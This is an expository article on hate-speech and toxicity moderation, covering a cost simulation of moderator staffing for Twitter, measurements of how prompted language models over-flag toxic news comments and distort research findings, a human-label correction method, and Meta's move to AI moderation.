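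The simulated system prevented 24.5% of engagement with hate at the staffing levels Twitter reported for late 2023, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. If one person read each tweet and worked twice as fast, about 3,600 moderators would be enough, costing 1.3% of revenue. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would cost 16.6% of revenue in the main simulation.

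Some of the assumptions make the task look harder than it is, since the simulation uses more than one reviewer per decision and many platforms use only one. Other assumptions make it look easier, such as that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, although the trained annotators often disagreed. The simulation also does not count harmless tweets that moderators might remove by mistake, and it uses the same ten minutes of engagement to choose tweets and to measure the exposure prevented. In reality, that engagement would already have happened, so the benefit depends on how well early popularity predicts later popularity. An earlier version of the paper estimated the cost of preventing 80% of engagement at 2.9% of revenue, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure.

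The audit did not test whether a prompted model could shorten the queue by checking the tweets that another classifier ranks highest.

### Language models on news comments

The 1.25 million news comments that Yue and Vance studied contain far more positive cases, although the labels record toxicity rather than hate speech. For 7.6% of the comments, a majority of raters judged the comment toxic.

The table shows how closely several models matched that majority. In the rows marked "matched", the researchers set the cut-off so that the model flagged about as many comments as the raters called toxic. Precision is calculated from the published rates.

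| Classifier | Flag rate | Kappa | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 0.25 | 65% | 19% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | 0.23 | 75% | 23% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 0.10 | 92% | 54% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, matched | 7.5% | 0.31 | 37% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched | 7.5% | 0.33 | 38% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, matched | 7.5% | 0.22 | 28% | 6% | 28% |
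| Detoxify (trained classifier) | 3.8% | 0.44 | 35% | 1% | 70% |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 0.43 | 60% | 7% | about 39% |

Qwen2.5-7B flagged most comments in a collection where fewer than one in twelve was toxic. It was still more likely to flag toxic comments (92%) than others (54%). This is some of the clearest evidence that a prompted model can over-flag that badly outside test sets with a high share of abuse. The two Claude models flagged about three times as many comments as the raters did.

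Matching the flag rate removed most of the false alarms but also greatly reduced recall, with Haiku's falling from 65% to 37%. Part of the change came from a different prompt, because the matched versions of the Claude models rated each comment from 0 to 100 instead of choosing among four answers. A single human rater had about the same precision as the matched Claude models but found far more of the comments that the other raters called toxic. This comparison makes a precision of 38% seem less alarming and the models' low recall more so.

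When Yue and Vance also showed Haiku the comment that each reply answered, its false positive rate on replies rose from about 19% to 27.5%.

The wording of the question mattered even more. The researchers also ran Haiku on two sets of conversations, from Reddit and Gab, that others had found by searching for hateful keywords. On Reddit, where 24% of comments were hateful by the reference labels, Haiku flagged 48% when asked about toxicity but only 15% when asked about hate speech. On Gab, where 43% were hateful, it flagged 64% for toxicity and 41% for hate speech. The published rates imply that the hate speech question had a precision of about 70% and a recall of about 44% on Reddit, and 83% and 78% on Gab. With a clear definition of hate speech, Haiku under-flagged on Reddit, missing more than half of the hateful comments. Its precision would be far lower on an ordinary feed.

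### How a model's errors change research findings

Researchers often use classifiers to study how people behave online and may assume that scattered errors will average out. Yue and Vance tested this assumption by measuring the same patterns with the human labels and with Haiku's.

| Pattern in news comments | Human majority | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in toxicity per level of reply | −0.12 points | +0.93 points |
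| Change in toxicity per doubling of thread length | +0.15 points | +1.93 points |
| Change in toxicity per doubling of an article's comments | +0.32 points | +1.43 points |
| Risk of a toxic reply after a toxic comment, relative to a non-toxic one | 2.39 | 1.80 |

Discussions become more toxic as people reply to one another when measured with Haiku's labels, but slightly less toxic when measured with the human labels. In repeated smaller samples of 10,000 comments, Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels about whether toxicity rises, falls or does neither 70% of the time. In samples of 50,000, they did so every time. Haiku's labels also changed the ranking of news sites. The human labels clearly separated 74 pairs of sites by their share of toxic comments, and Haiku's labels reversed the order of 16 of those pairs.

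Errors that are equally common everywhere shrink a real difference but can't reverse it. Here they would shrink it to 0.46 of its size (0.65 − 0.19), so a fall of 0.12 points would have become a fall of about 0.06. Haiku's false alarms were more common deeper in the threads, mainly because people who reply to each other write "you" more often. Second-person words appear in 23% of non-toxic comments that start a thread and in 61% of those at least six replies down.

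A classifier can have a respectable kappa and still produce a false trend. Yue and Vance give the example of a classifier that finds 80% of toxic comments in threads where 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. If its false positive rate is 5% at the start and rises by one percentage point with each reply, its kappa is 0.58, but the measured share of toxic comments rises by 0.9 percentage points per level. They also prove that, on their data, even a kappa of 0.9 is compatible with anything from a clear fall to a clear rise in toxicity.

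The obvious remedies did not work well. At the matched flag rate, Haiku's error in the first pattern was about a third as large, but the result still had the wrong direction. Adding eight demonstrations, half of them toxic, raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the error by 0.29 points per level. The error also grew when the prompt said that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, and when the model was allowed to reason at length before answering. The standard statistical correction divides the result by 0.46, which increases Haiku's false rise from 0.93 points to 2.02.

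What did work was collecting some human labels and using the model only to make them go further. In the method that Yue and Vance propose, a statistical model first predicts the chance *pᵢ* that people would call comment *i* toxic, using the language model's output among other information. Human raters then label a random selection of comments, and the estimate is

estimate = Σ *bᵢpᵢ* + Σ *bᵢ*(*Zᵢ* − *pᵢ*)/*πᵢ*

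The first sum covers all comments, and the second covers only those that people labelled. *Zᵢ* is the human label (1 or 0), *πᵢ* is the known probability of selecting that comment for labelling, and *bᵢ* is its weight in the quantity being estimated. The second sum cancels the prediction errors on average, however bad the predictions are. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

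The same formula estimates prevalence when *bᵢ* is set to one divided by the number of comments. This estimate could replace the raw flag rate as a measure of how much hate is on a platform, though estimating very rare hate would require many more human labels than estimating toxicity in news comments.

### What platforms disclose

The Twitter audit is unusual because it also measured what a platform did. Five months after the tweets were posted, about 20% of the hateful ones were gone, fewer than half of them because Twitter had suspended the account. In the samples by language, hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets and adult content was 17 points more likely. Twitter's problem with hate speech in 2022 was mainly that it left it online. These disappearance rates do not show how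 good its classifiers were, since a platform can detect a post and decide not to act.

Meta has since moved more of its moderation from people to AI. The company told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that it had begun testing more advanced AI systems earlier that year. In its latest tests, these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations. Users can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

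*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees described the change very differently. They told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some moderation teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff, and employees said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

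Both accounts can be true. An average improvement across all languages and rules could hide worse results for Arabic posts or for people who quote abuse to condemn it. A wrongful removal also does more harm if nobody is available to reverse it, even when such removals have become rarer. But the employees gave no error counts, and their complaints cover moderation in general, so we can't tell from them how often the systems mistake harmless posts for hate speech.

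Meta's percentages don't show precision either, because they are relative to a baseline that isn't given. Suppose that "mistakes" means wrongful removals and that 20 of every 100 removals by human reviewers are wrong. With 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, precision would rise from 80% to about 83%. If half of the human removals are wrong, the same changes would raise precision from 50% to about 56%.

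The statement also combines all kinds of violations, with no separate result for hate speech. It omits the share of test posts that broke the rules and the share that the systems flagged. If the test used posts that users had already reported, precision on ordinary posts would be lower. The statement doesn't specify whether the new systems are prompted language models, fine-tuned classifiers or a mixture. Without seeing the prompts or policies, outsiders can't tell whether the systems separate offensive speech from hate or exempt quotations.

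Publishing a confusion matrix for hate speech on a random sample of posts in each major language would fill most of these gaps. Outside researchers could produce comparable data for Twitter in 2022 because the company still gave them broad access to public tweets.
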